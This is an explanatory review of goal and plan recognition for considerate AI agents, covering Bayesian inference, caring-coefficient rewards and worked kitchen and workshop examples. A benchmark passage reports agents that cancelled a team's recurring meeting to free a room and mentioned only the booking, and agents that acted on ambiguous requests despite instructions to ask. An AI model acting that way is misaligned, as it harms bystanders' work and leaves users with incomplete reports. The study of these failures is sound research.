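# Goal and plan recognition errors in agents that try to be considerate of others

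## Why a considerate agent has to guess other people's goals

A considerate agent has an objective that includes both its own task and how its actions affect other people's ability to reach their goals. It may be a robot in a workshop or a program with access to somebody's calendar. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to learning agents by adding a term to the reward for how well others could do once the agent has finished. To calculate that term, the agent needs some notion of what the others want, but people seldom state their goals. So it has to infer them from behaviour, which computer scientists call goal recognition, and use that inference to decide what to leave alone.

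### The side-effect problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room and rewards it only for that. A vase of water stands on the shortest path. Even without a malfunction, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because its objective gives the same score to a room with a vase and a room without one. An objective that covers one aspect of the world gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task is worth a large disruption. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anybody could list every such thing in advance.

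*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests software agents on 268 cases in which a new task needs something that a task already under way is using. Across 17 models, 44.5% of runs finished the new task and broke the old one. In 31.9% of those runs, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. In one case, the user asked for an eight-seat room and client invitations. The only suitable room was booked for a team's recurring meeting, so the agent cancelled the meeting, booked the room and reported only the booking.

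These figures don't measure how often agents do damage in ordinary work, because Xie and colleagues put a conflict into every case. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that on WorkBench, a set of 690 office tasks, unintended harmful actions fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5. The benchmark was revised in between, so the comparison is a little rough. Better models do less accidental harm on WorkBench, but it is less clear whether that holds when somebody else's work is in the way, and Fable was not among the 17 models in ClashBench.

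Some of the remaining damage comes from guessing what a person wants. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a test task that asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when the thread holds two messages with that subject. All 11 models had system instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but on the ambiguous tasks they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, compared with an average of 8.4% unauthorised changes on the other tasks. These agents had a user they could ask, whereas a bystander usually hasn't given the agent any request.

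### Why people matter more than change

Amodei and colleagues explain why penalising change is a flawed way to prevent side effects. A robot that loses reward whenever the world departs from its starting state will also resist changes that other people make, and changes that would have happened anyway. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stood still, but standing still is a poor baseline for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. The measure of change also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

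A side effect is a problem when it harms other people's interests, not simply because it changes something. *Be Considerate* says, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Yet a physically trivial change can do a great deal of harm. In one of the paper's test worlds, the factory has only one key, and an agent that leaves with it stops the next agent from working at all.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example of a robot chef in the shared kitchen of a student dormitory. The robot should clean up after itself, keep allergens apart, and not finish the milk if someone may need it later. Finishing the milk matters only because someone else might want it, so the robot has to guess who wants what.

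An agent could try to keep as many options as possible open for everyone instead of guessing their goals. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yuqing Du and others in which an assistant that tried to increase a person's general control over the situation sometimes did better than assistants that tried to infer the person's goal. But protecting every option limits what the agent can do. For example, a robot chef that never uses an ingredient anyone could conceivably want can't cook much. Options can also conflict, as when one student's plans rule out another's. Giving every possibility the same weight is also a guess, because it assumes that people are equally likely to want each one.

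### From behaviour to protection

*Be Considerate* assumes the agent already has probabilities over what others value. It lists as a limitation that it does not say how to obtain realistic ones, and suggests observing the environment, simulation or crowdsourcing. Goal recognition uses observation. The agent watches some behaviour, assigns probabilities to a list of candidate goals, chooses which options to protect, and acts. A robot deciding where to set down a pallet in a shared workshop goes through the same steps as the robot chef.

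Most of the vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of computer science that studies how to find sequences of actions. A *state* is how things stand at a given moment. An *action* turns one state into another and has a *cost*, such as time or effort. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and a *goal* is a condition that some states meet and others do not. An *option* is something a person could still do; formally, a course of action together with the states from which the person can start it (the usual definition adds a rule for when it ends). Making porridge is an option in any state where the kitchen has milk. If the robot leaves some milk and makes a plainer sauce as a result, porridge is a *protected option*.

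Goal recognition runs planning backwards. A planner starts from a goal and looks for actions; a recogniser starts from actions and looks for the goal. Most recognisers that put probabilities on goals use Bayes' rule, which needs two ingredients. The *prior* is the probability the observer gives a goal before seeing anything. The *likelihood* is the probability that someone with that goal would behave as this person did. The rule multiplies the two for each goal and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one, and the result is the *posterior*:

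posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all candidate goals)

Suppose a student walks into the shared kitchen and the robot considers two goals, porridge and salad. Based on past mornings, it gives porridge a prior probability of 0.4 and salad 0.6. The student takes out a bowl. Suppose people making salad start with a bowl 60% of the time, while people making porridge more often reach for a pan and start with a bowl 30% of the time.

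| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood of taking a bowl first | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porridge (needs the milk) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Salad | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The products add up to 0.48, and dividing each product by 0.48 gives the last column. If the student takes another action, the robot repeats the calculation with 0.25 and 0.75 as the new priors.

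The priors and likelihoods here are invented, and in practice the likelihoods are the hard part to estimate. Most methods derive them from the effort each plan takes, assuming that people favour plans that take less. The posterior alone doesn't determine what to do with the milk. Whether a one-in-four chance that someone wants porridge justifies a plainer sauce depends on how bad it is to go without breakfast.

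### Goals, plans and people who know they have an audience

*Plan recognition* goes further than goal recognition and infers how the person means to reach the goal. Some papers use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference affects what a considerate agent protects. A robot that knows the student wants porridge can infer that it should leave the milk, but not whether it should clear the hob, because the student may use the microwave. Masters and Vered point out in *What's the Context?* (2021), a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, that an observer who has identified the plan has also identified the goal, but the reverse is not always true.

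Masters and Vered also distinguish three kinds of observed person. In *keyhole* recognition, the person is unaware of the observer or unaffected by it. In *intended* recognition, the person cooperates and tries to make their goal clear. In the third case, the person tries to deceive the observer. Papers usually assume the keyhole case unless they state otherwise.

People behave differently when they want someone to understand them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 experiment in which participants moved through a grid to one of three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. Over three trials per goal, those showing a partner took the more revealing route 1.82 times on average, against 1.05 for the others, although arriving at the goal already revealed which one it was.

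An observer therefore has to decide whether a person is just pursuing their own goal or also trying to teach it something, and Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and wants to learn whether walking on the grass is too. It sees a person take the pavement. Someone just going about their business would take the pavement half the time if the grass is allowed and always if it is forbidden, so a robot that starts from even odds should put the probability of "forbidden" at two thirds. A robot that expects the person to be teaching it would be much more confident that the grass is forbidden, because someone who wanted to show that it was allowed would have walked on it. That robot is overconfident if the person was just going about their business.

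Milli and Dragan prove that, whenever a robot and a person share the same payoff, mistaking an ordinary person for one who is trying to teach is never better than the reverse mistake, and can be worse. On data from Ho and colleagues' second experiment, the robot that assumed ordinary behaviour did at least as well as the one that assumed teaching, even with participants who were trying to teach.

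Guessing a person's goal from their actions can also leave them unable to correct a wrong guess. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the first shape requires the next block at the side, while the second allows it at the side or on top. The person wants the first shape and puts the block at the side. The likelihood of that move is 1 under the first shape and ½ under the second. If the robot started with a belief of 0.3 in the first shape, its posterior is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46, so it goes on to finish the second. Putting the block on top would have been worse, since that fits only the second shape. Whenever the robot's starting belief in the first shape is below one third, no move by the person will correct it. A robot that expects the person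 to signal their goal through their moves avoids this problem, at least in the class of games the paper covers.

For a considerate agent, the ordinary reading is the safer default with bystanders like the student making breakfast, who may not know that the robot draws any conclusions from bowls. The person in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's paper, by contrast, is working with the robot and knows that it is watching.

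### How the guess goes wrong

Recognisers lean on simplifications. Masters and Vered list the usual ones, among them that the person chooses plans with an eye to cost and has a single goal that does not change. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, state another that is nearly universal, that the true goal is on the list of candidates. Five errors matter most for protection:

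- *Ambiguous openings*: the first stretch of behaviour fits the best plans for several goals equally well, so an agent that decides at that point is mostly acting on its prior.
- *Imperfect planners*: people take habitual or roundabout routes, and an observer that expects efficient ones reads the detour as evidence for a different goal, or misses what the habit gives away.
- *Explorers*: someone who is looking around and has not settled on anything gets credited with a goal.
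- *Overconfidence*: the agent's probabilities are more extreme than its evidence supports, and it stops protecting options that people may well still want.
- *Missing goals*: the person's real goal is not among the candidates, which gives it a probability of zero that no later observation can raise.

A recogniser can fail even when its list of goals is right and the person plans efficiently. Abdelwahed and colleagues generated five plans for the same arrangement of lettered blocks, removed half the actions from each at random, and gave the rest to a leading recogniser, which named the right goal for one of the five. A recogniser can also fail because it doesn't know a person's habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves home heading east, which is an equally good start towards the grocery or the workplace. A standard recogniser cannot tell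 which is the goal, but an observer who knew that this person always goes to the grocery through the park to the north would guess the workplace.

### Why these errors are hard to notice

Most predictions about other agents are eventually checked. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some of the interaction history and returns a prediction, for instance of that agent's next action. If that prediction is wrong, the error normally becomes clear when the agent acts.

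A considerate agent that guesses wrong may not get that correction, because acting on the guess can change what the person does. In the kitchen example, the robot gives salad a probability of 0.75 and uses the last of the milk. The student wanted porridge but finds no milk and makes a salad instead. The robot's mistake has produced what looks like strong evidence for salad, and if the robot updates its priors from mornings like this one, it will protect the milk even less tomorrow.

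The person who set the task may not notice either. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but causes unintended damage along the way. It warns that the finished task can reassure users so much that they miss the damage.

Losing an option matters more when it can't be restored. Someone can buy more milk, but other losses are permanent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, singles out irreversible or hard-to-reverse side effects as the ones an agent should most avoid.

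People sometimes reveal that they wanted an option that is closed to them. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) gives the example of a person who stops for a long while outside a locked conference room. An onlooker would guess that this person wanted to get in. Most goal recognisers use only actions and struggle with such cases. If the robot had locked the door because it assumed nobody needed the room, the pause might be its only evidence that somebody did.

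## Turning beliefs about goals into a choice of what to protect

Whether the robot chef should leave the milk depends on the probabilities, how much a missed breakfast matters, and how cautious the designer wants the robot to be. Alamdari and colleagues put the last two into the extra reward term for other people. Their agent then learns, by trial and error (reinforcement learning), the behaviour that earns the most total reward.

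### A reward with other people in it

The agent does its task alone, and afterwards other people use the same place for whatever they want to do. While it works, the agent earns its own reward, which in most of the examples is −1 per step. When it finishes, it receives one further amount:

final amount = α × F(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves behind, F scores that state for the people who come next, and α is the *caring coefficient*, the weight on other people's losses relative to the agent's own. The published formula also multiplies the agent's own reward by a coefficient, set to 1 in the examples below, and includes a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less.

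F requires a measure of how good a state is for somebody else. Reinforcement learning provides the *value function* V, which gives the total reward a person can expect from each state onward. If every step has a reward of −1 and a student needs six steps to make porridge, the current state of the kitchen has a value of −6 for a student who wants porridge. A student who wants salad has a different V. A belief about goals therefore becomes a list of value functions with a probability P(V) for each. The list can represent several people, several possible goals of one person, or both.

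Alamdari and colleagues give three ways to calculate F:

- *Expected-value rule*: add up P(V) × V(s′) over the whole list.
- *Worst-case rule*: take the lowest V(s′) among all the value functions with a probability above zero.
- *No-worse-off rule*: add up P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state.

Under the expected-value rule, any change in the probabilities changes the score. The worst-case rule uses the probabilities only to decide which goals are on the list, so a goal with a probability of 0.001 counts as much as one with 0.9. The no-worse-off rule caps each value at its starting level, so the agent loses reward for making somebody worse off but gains none for making them better off.

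Another version uses options instead of values. For each option, the agent knows the set of states from which somebody could start it, and F is the total probability of the options that people can still start from s′. If all options are equally likely, F is the share of them still open. This version is cruder because it counts an option as open however long it takes to carry out, but the agent doesn't have to estimate what anybody would gain from the option.

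If the reward the agent receives at the end is negative, the agent may do best by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under the expected-value rule when every step gives the agent a negative reward, there is no discounting, and the agent has some way to finish.

### What a correct belief buys

The first test used the expected-value rule in a simulated kitchen, with α set to 1. Alamdari and colleagues counted how many more steps each cook took than that cook would have needed in the original kitchen with nobody else to consider. The table lists the agent's extra steps first and the next cook's second.

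| What the agent's reward includes | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task only | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Its own possible future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next cook's task | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the agent spends a step closing the fridge so that the remaining ingredients don't spoil. In Peanut, its cooking contaminates the kitchen. One step of cleaning would be enough for most cooks, but the next cook has an allergy and needs a two-step disinfection. In Salt, the agent has to put the shaker back on a shelf. In Cookies, it can turn on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps of preheating.

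The middle row uses the same rule as the bottom row, except that the agent evaluates the kitchen as if it were the next cook. So the row also shows what the expected-value rule does with a wrong belief about who is coming. In Salad and Cookies the mistake does no harm, because the two cooks need the same things. In Salt the tall agent may leave the shaker on the top shelf, and the shorter cook who comes next needs an extra step. In Peanut the agent has no allergy, so it does the one-step clean, and the next cook can't cook.

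A mail-room test used the version that counts options. Five people may need a key to collect packages, and the agent has to leave it in one of three storage places. Two people can enter the nearest room, four can enter the second room, and all five can reach the common area, which is furthest away. The agent doesn't know who will come next, so it gives each person a probability of one fifth.

| α | Where the agent leaves the key | Share of people who can reach it |
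|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearest room | 40% |
| 5 | Second room | 80% |
| 25 | Common area | 100% |

Alamdari and colleagues describe α as a "budget" for how much extra effort the agent will accept to keep an option open. For example, leaving discounting aside, moving the key from the second room to the common area adds 20 percentage points of access, which justifies up to 0.2 × 5 = 1 extra step when α is 5 and 0.2 × 25 = 5 extra steps when α is 25. The longer walk must therefore have added between one and five steps.

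The coefficient can also differ from person to person. In one test, the agent's shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever anyone walks through it. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the agent takes the short path, and with 1 it walks around. With 10 it gives up 50 to build a fence, which also keeps out a third person and lengthens that person's route.

In nearly all of these tests, the agent started with the right belief. Alamdari and colleagues gave it the true value function, or a short list of possible ones with equal probabilities. They warn that an inaccurate distribution could lead the agent to fail other people or actively harm them.

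### Methods that leave out other people's goals

The middle row of the kitchen table is modeled on an earlier method from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that a broken vase matters because somebody may later ask the same agent to put flowers in it. The method therefore gives the agent extra reward for being able to complete a future task. The task is to reach a state drawn at random from all the states the world could be in, each equally likely. Reaching that state is worth at most 1, and less the longer it would take.

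An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible doesn't need to recognise anyone's goal, but it can still interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues put such an agent in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, every future task involving it becomes impossible, so the agent took a detour to remove the dish from the belt. To prevent this, they compared the agent's behaviour with a *baseline* in which it stands still. The agent then got no credit for keeping open a task that would have become impossible anyway, and it left the sushi alone.

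In a world without chance events, the baseline calculation takes the lower of two values, as the no-worse-off rule does, but it replaces the starting state with what would have happened anyway. This matters when other people act while the agent is working, because a robot that measures harm from the starting state would count the diner's meal as a loss. The problem doesn't arise for Alamdari and colleagues, because nobody else moves until their agent has finished, and they leave other reference points to future work.

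Another approach is to assume that other people share the agent's preferences. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an agent that imagines swapping places with someone, estimates how good that position would be by its own standards, and averages this estimate with its own value, using a selfishness weight. In their test, a robot shares a room with a wandering cat and earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps working. Collisions can damage either of them. The more selfish robots survived more easily because they harmed the cat, which removed the only danger in the room. The less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without hurting it.

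The swap works here because a collision is bad for both the robot and the cat. It helps little when their goals differ. A robot that wants to deliver a pallet, for example, would judge a potter's position by how well it suits pallet delivery. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards are specific to a particular agent or task.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to get around this by valuing the other person's position with many randomly generated reward functions and averaging the results. Their test comes from a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. Where rescue required a detour, their agent took it and broke the vat, while the empathic agent of Bussmann and colleagues did poorly. Random goals are enough here because being trapped is bad under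 almost any goal, but a robot can't use them to work out whether a person wants the kiln or the lathe. Tong and colleagues considered inferring other people's rewards from behaviour but rejected it as too complex and slow.

### Protecting a goal or protecting a plan

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to automated planning, where the agent computes a sequence of actions from a description of the world instead of learning by trial and error. The planner receives a weighted list of goals that other agents may have, and looks for the plan that minimizes the total weight of the goals it makes impossible. If the weights are the probabilities of what the next agent wants, this plan has the best chance of leaving that agent's goal within reach, so the method is closely related to the expected-value rule.

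In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory. Animals can't cross the oil, and the truck can clean up only three patches. Driving straight there blocks three goals, because it cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. A different plan that cleans up three patches blocks only one goal.

Klassen and colleagues also score plans by how many *plans* of other agents they ruin. After the truck's better trip, the raccoon can still get to the fountain, but oil covers its intended route and it has to find another. A robot that has inferred the raccoon's goal but not its plan can't prevent that.

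Ordinary planning made at least one listed goal impossible in three of ten test problems, and it ruined at least two listed plans in all ten. Protecting goals left no goals blocked except in the truck problem, but it took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. Klassen and colleagues caution that results like these depend heavily on the problems chosen.

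### The pallet

A small example shows how an error in the belief affects the decision. A robot in a shared workshop has to put down a pallet. A person has just come in and is heading for either the kiln or the lathe. After watching them, the robot believes they want the kiln with probability p and the lathe with probability 1 − p. It can put the pallet in one of four places. Each step it takes reduces its reward by 1, and a person who finds the thing they want blocked has their reward reduced by 10. The caring coefficient α is 1.

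| Place | Extra steps | What it blocks | Total cost if the person wants the kiln | Total cost if they want the lathe | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiln door | 0 | Kiln | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Lathe door | 1 | Lathe | 1 | 11 | 1 + 10(1 − p) |
| Yard | 4 | Bicycle shed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Depot | 7 | Nothing | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The expected-value rule picks the place with the lowest figure in the last column. The kiln door beats the yard when 10p is less than 4, so when p is below 0.4. The lathe door beats the yard when 1 + 10(1 − p) is less than 4, so when p is above 0.7. Between 0.4 and 0.7 the robot takes the pallet to the yard. It never goes to the depot, since the yard is nearer and the robot's list of goals does not include the shed that the yard blocks.

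Most errors in p don't change what the robot does. A robot with p at 0.45 when the evidence supports 0.65 still goes to the yard. An error matters when it moves p across 0.4 or 0.7, and near those thresholds a tiny error is enough. If the person does want the kiln, a robot with p at 0.39 causes a total cost of 10, and a robot with p at 0.41 causes a cost of 4. Overconfidence is harmful in both directions. If the evidence supports 0.6, a robot with p at 0.75 uses the lathe door, at an expected cost of 5 instead of 4, and a robot with p at 0.2 uses the kiln door, at an expected cost of 6.

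A wrong estimate of the stakes has the same effect as a wrong probability. If a blocked kiln would ruin a batch of pots, a loss of 20, the kiln door is the best choice only while p is below 0.2. Alamdari and colleagues raise this as a general difficulty, because people's gains and losses differ in size and there is no agreed way to put them on one scale.

Changing α moves both thresholds. For any α above 0.7, they are 0.4 ÷ α and 1 − 0.3 ÷ α, so an α of 2 gives 0.2 and 0.85, and the robot needs much better evidence before it blocks either door. When α is 0.7 or less, the yard is never strictly the best choice. At 0.5, for example, the robot's choice switches directly from the kiln door to the lathe door when p passes 0.6. A designer who distrusts the robot's beliefs can therefore raise α to get some protection against errors in them, but the robot will walk more.

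Under the worst-case rule, both goals count as possible for any p strictly between 0 and 1, so the kiln door scores 10, the lathe door 11, the yard 4 and the depot 7, and the robot always goes to the yard. This protects it from bad probability estimates but also stops it from using good ones. With p at 0.05, it walks four steps to avoid an expected loss of half a step. Bayes' rule reduces a goal's probability to exactly zero only if the observed behaviour would have been impossible for somebody with that goal, so this robot may never stop protecting both doors. If a programmer deletes goals below, say, 1%, the robot switches from the yard to the kiln door at that cut-off.

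The no-worse-off rule gives the same result as the expected-value rule here. Nothing blocks any door at the start, so the robot cannot improve anyone's position, and the cap on improvements has no effect.

### Help with a goal nobody has

The two rules can lead to different actions when the robot can make things better. Suppose the pallet is already in the yard and somebody has left a crate against the kiln door. The robot could drag the crate aside in three steps. Under the expected-value rule, it does so when 10p > 3, or p > 0.3. If the person wanted the lathe, the robot has spent three steps without helping them.

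That waste is mild, but trying to help can also do harm. Suppose the only free floor is in front of the lathe. Leaving the crate has an expected cost of 10p, and moving it costs 3 + 10(1 − p), so the robot moves it when p is above 0.65. If the robot wrongly believes p is 0.8 and the person wants the lathe, it blocks a path that was clear, and its reward function scores the move as helpful.

Under the no-worse-off rule, the robot leaves the crate where it is in both cases. The kiln was blocked at the start, so unblocking it doesn't count as a gain, while the three steps and the newly blocked lathe still count as losses. The drawback is that the robot leaves the crate there even when p is 1 and the person is standing in front of the kiln with a tray of pots.

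In a test by Alamdari and colleagues, the three rules lead to different choices. Six agents with different entrances want to play with a doll, one after another, and the first has to decide where to leave it. With α at 10, the first agent leaves the doll near the majority under the expected-value rule, and where the longest walk is as short as possible under the worst-case rule. Under the no-worse-off rule, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six.

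An agent can help too much even when its belief about the other's goal is right. In the factory with the single key, a small α is enough to make the first agent return the key, and it loses little by doing so. As α rises further, the first agent starts hauling materials for the second, and the two agents' average reward falls.

### Experiments that infer the goals

All the rules above take the belief as given. A full test would watch people, compute a posterior over candidate goals, feed it into one of the three rules and measure which options survive. None of the experiments described here does all of that. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) appear to come closest in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and they contrast their work with that of Alamdari and colleagues on this point. Their agent observes another agent and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from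 its behaviour what rewards it seems to be pursuing. It then learns from a blend of the inferred rewards and its own. The weights in the blend are not fixed, and they shift towards the other agent when that agent stands to do much worse.

In one game the learner is Pac-Man, who earns 50 points for harming a ghost after eating a power pellet. The sympathetic version kept a high win rate and harmed the ghost less often. In another, the learner can open a door that lets the other agent reach its pellets, but takes a penalty of 1 for doing so. Unlike the purely selfish version, the sympathetic one had a reason to open it.

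The method produces a single estimate of the other agent's rewards, without probabilities, so it cannot account for uncertainty when choosing an action. In the workshop, a robot that keeps only its best guess treats p as 0 or 1, so it would block one door or the other and never choose the yard.

Some evidence suggests that bad inference leads to less considerate behaviour. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024) reran the sympathetic agent in new games against a method that interprets the other agent by analogy with the learner's own preferences. In one door game, the sympathetic agent wrongly inferred that the other agent disliked having the door open. Its door-opening rate was 0.17, against 0.40 and 0.38 for two versions of the new method. *EMOTE* attributes the difference to the wrong inference, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a comparison agent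 with a hand-written translation of the other agent's preferences gave the most plausible rewards and still managed only 0.19.

A game in which the agents can hurt each other gives a cleaner result. The older method failed to infer that the other agent minded being harmed, and had a harm rate of 0.45. The two versions of the new method had rates of 0.24 and 0.17, and the hand-written translation had a rate of 0.10. However, *EMOTE* attributes part of the older method's trouble to the way it scales inferred rewards to match the learner's own.

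Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use Bayesian methods to separate what each agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. They do this by placing agents in varied groups, and then generate new behaviour at any chosen level of altruism. Separating the two helps a considerate agent, because someone carrying clay to the kiln may be doing it for a colleague.

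The argument that recognition errors change which options a considerate agent protects therefore combines separate results. Work on considerate rewards shows how agents act on beliefs they are given, and work on goal recognition shows how such beliefs go wrong. The thresholds in the pallet example connect the two, but they are calculated from invented costs. The harm rates in *EMOTE* come closest to measuring the whole process.

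## Scoring candidate goals against observed behaviour

The pallet robot decides where to put its load by comparing p, the probability that the person wants the kiln, with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7. To get p, it scores each candidate goal against what the person has done so far. Early recognisers did this by matching behaviour to handwritten plans. In 2009 and 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed how a planner could generate the plans instead, and many later recognisers build on their method.

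### Matching behaviour to a plan library

A *plan library* lists goals and the steps that lead to each one. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) gives a small example with four goals: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting and robbing a bank both start with getting a gun. An observer who sees somebody get a gun can't deduce anything from the library alone, because the person may want the gun for a purpose the library omits. So Kautz assumes that the library is complete, which lets the observer conclude that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank.

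If the person next goes to a bank, they may be robbing it, or they may be cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. Kautz also assumes that the explanation with the fewest separate goals is the right one, which implies robbery.

After the first observation, the method does not show whether hunting or robbery is more likely. Kautz notes that probabilistic methods have an advantage here because they can account for some plans being more common than others. A list of possible plans would be enough for an agent that uses the worst-case rule, but the expected-value rule also needs their probabilities.

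A library also has to contain every way of reaching each goal, so Kautz recommends the method only for stereotyped behaviour. Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, wrote four small libraries for simulated soccer teams. A run forward followed by a kick fitted a listed plan, but no library could account for the same sequence with a turn towards another player in between. Libraries remain in use, and *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) lists them as one of three families of recogniser, alongside methods that use a planner and methods that learn from data.

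### Using a planner to filter goals

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a description of the available actions: what each one requires, what it changes and what it costs. The observer adds the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. For each goal, the method then takes three steps:

1. Find the cost of the cheapest plan for the goal.
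2. Find the cost of the cheapest plan for the goal that includes all the observed actions in the order they happened. Other actions may come in between, so the observer need not have seen everything.
3. Keep the goal if the two costs are equal, and drop it otherwise.

Planners don't normally accept observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the problem description for each observed action. A marker becomes true only when its action follows the previous observed one, and the goal requires every marker to be true.

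In one example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. When the plan must include the observed actions, "tray" still takes 14 but the other two words take more, so the method keeps only "tray".

The tests covered more than 2,400 problems of four kinds. In the block problems, which had about 20 candidate words, an average of around 10 words remained possible when 10% of the actions were visible, and 1.2 when all of them were. An exact answer for these problems took 20 minutes or more. A rough estimate that skipped the search took less than half a second, and its set of goals overlapped with the exact set by 74% to 94%.

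The filter assumes that people plan perfectly, so one wasted step can remove a person's real goal from the list of candidates. Even an agent that uses the worst-case rule would then stop protecting that goal.

### From a filter to probabilities

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, removed the assumption of perfect planning. For each goal, an unmodified planner runs twice. It finds the cheapest plan that complies with the observations, meaning that it includes all the observed actions in order, and the cheapest plan that does not comply. A plan fails to comply if it leaves out even one observed action or changes the order. The score is the difference between the two costs:

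Δ = cost of the cheapest complying plan − cost of the cheapest non-complying plan

The method assumes that the probability of each kind of behaviour shrinks exponentially with its cost, in proportion to e^(−β × cost), where β is the rationality parameter. Dividing the probability of complying by the probability of not complying gives e^(−βΔ). The two probabilities must add up to one, so the likelihood of the observations under a goal is:

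likelihood = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βΔ))

This S-shaped function is called a sigmoid. When Δ is negative, behaving differently would have a higher cost for somebody with that goal, so the likelihood of the observed behaviour is above one half. The likelihood is exactly one half when Δ is zero and below one half when Δ is positive. Some descriptions subtract the costs in the opposite order and drop the minus sign from the exponent, which gives the same result. Making only one of these changes causes evidence for a goal to count against it, and vice versa.

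Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors. In one of the paper's examples, a person walks across a grid towards one of six goals by a route that is not the shortest to any of them, so the 2009 filter would drop all six. After six moves, the route has cost a person heading for goal A about 3.2 more than the best alternative, and a person heading for goal C about 0.8 more. If β is 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so with equal priors C is more than seven times as likely. The person was going to E, which the method identified as the only likely goal after 11 moves.

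Ramírez and Geffner justify comparing the behaviour with a plan that avoids it, rather than with the optimal plan, using the example of a person who starts walking straight ahead in a grid that allows no diagonal moves. One goal, M, lies directly ahead, and two others, L and R, lie ahead and off to the sides. Walking straight ahead is the start of a shortest route to all three. Somebody going to L or R could have started sideways without taking a longer route, but somebody going to M would have needed two extra steps. M therefore has a Δ of −2, and the others have 0. With equal priors and β at 1, M gets a probability of 0.47 and the others 0.27 each.

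### How well the scores identified the goal

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method on six kinds of problem. They generated a plan for a hidden goal, gave the recogniser a random sample of the plan's actions and checked whether it ranked the hidden goal most likely, alone or tied. They compared an optimal planner, which always finds the lowest-cost plan, with a greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds. Each percentage below is an average over 15 problems.

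| Problem | Average number of candidate goals | Optimal planner, 10% of actions seen | Optimal planner, 50% seen | Greedy planner, 10% seen | Greedy planner, 50% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling a word with blocks | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Moving keys around a grid | 7.5 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Attacking computer servers | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 90% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
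| Moving around a campus | 2 | 93% | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Preparing a meal | 3 | 88% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

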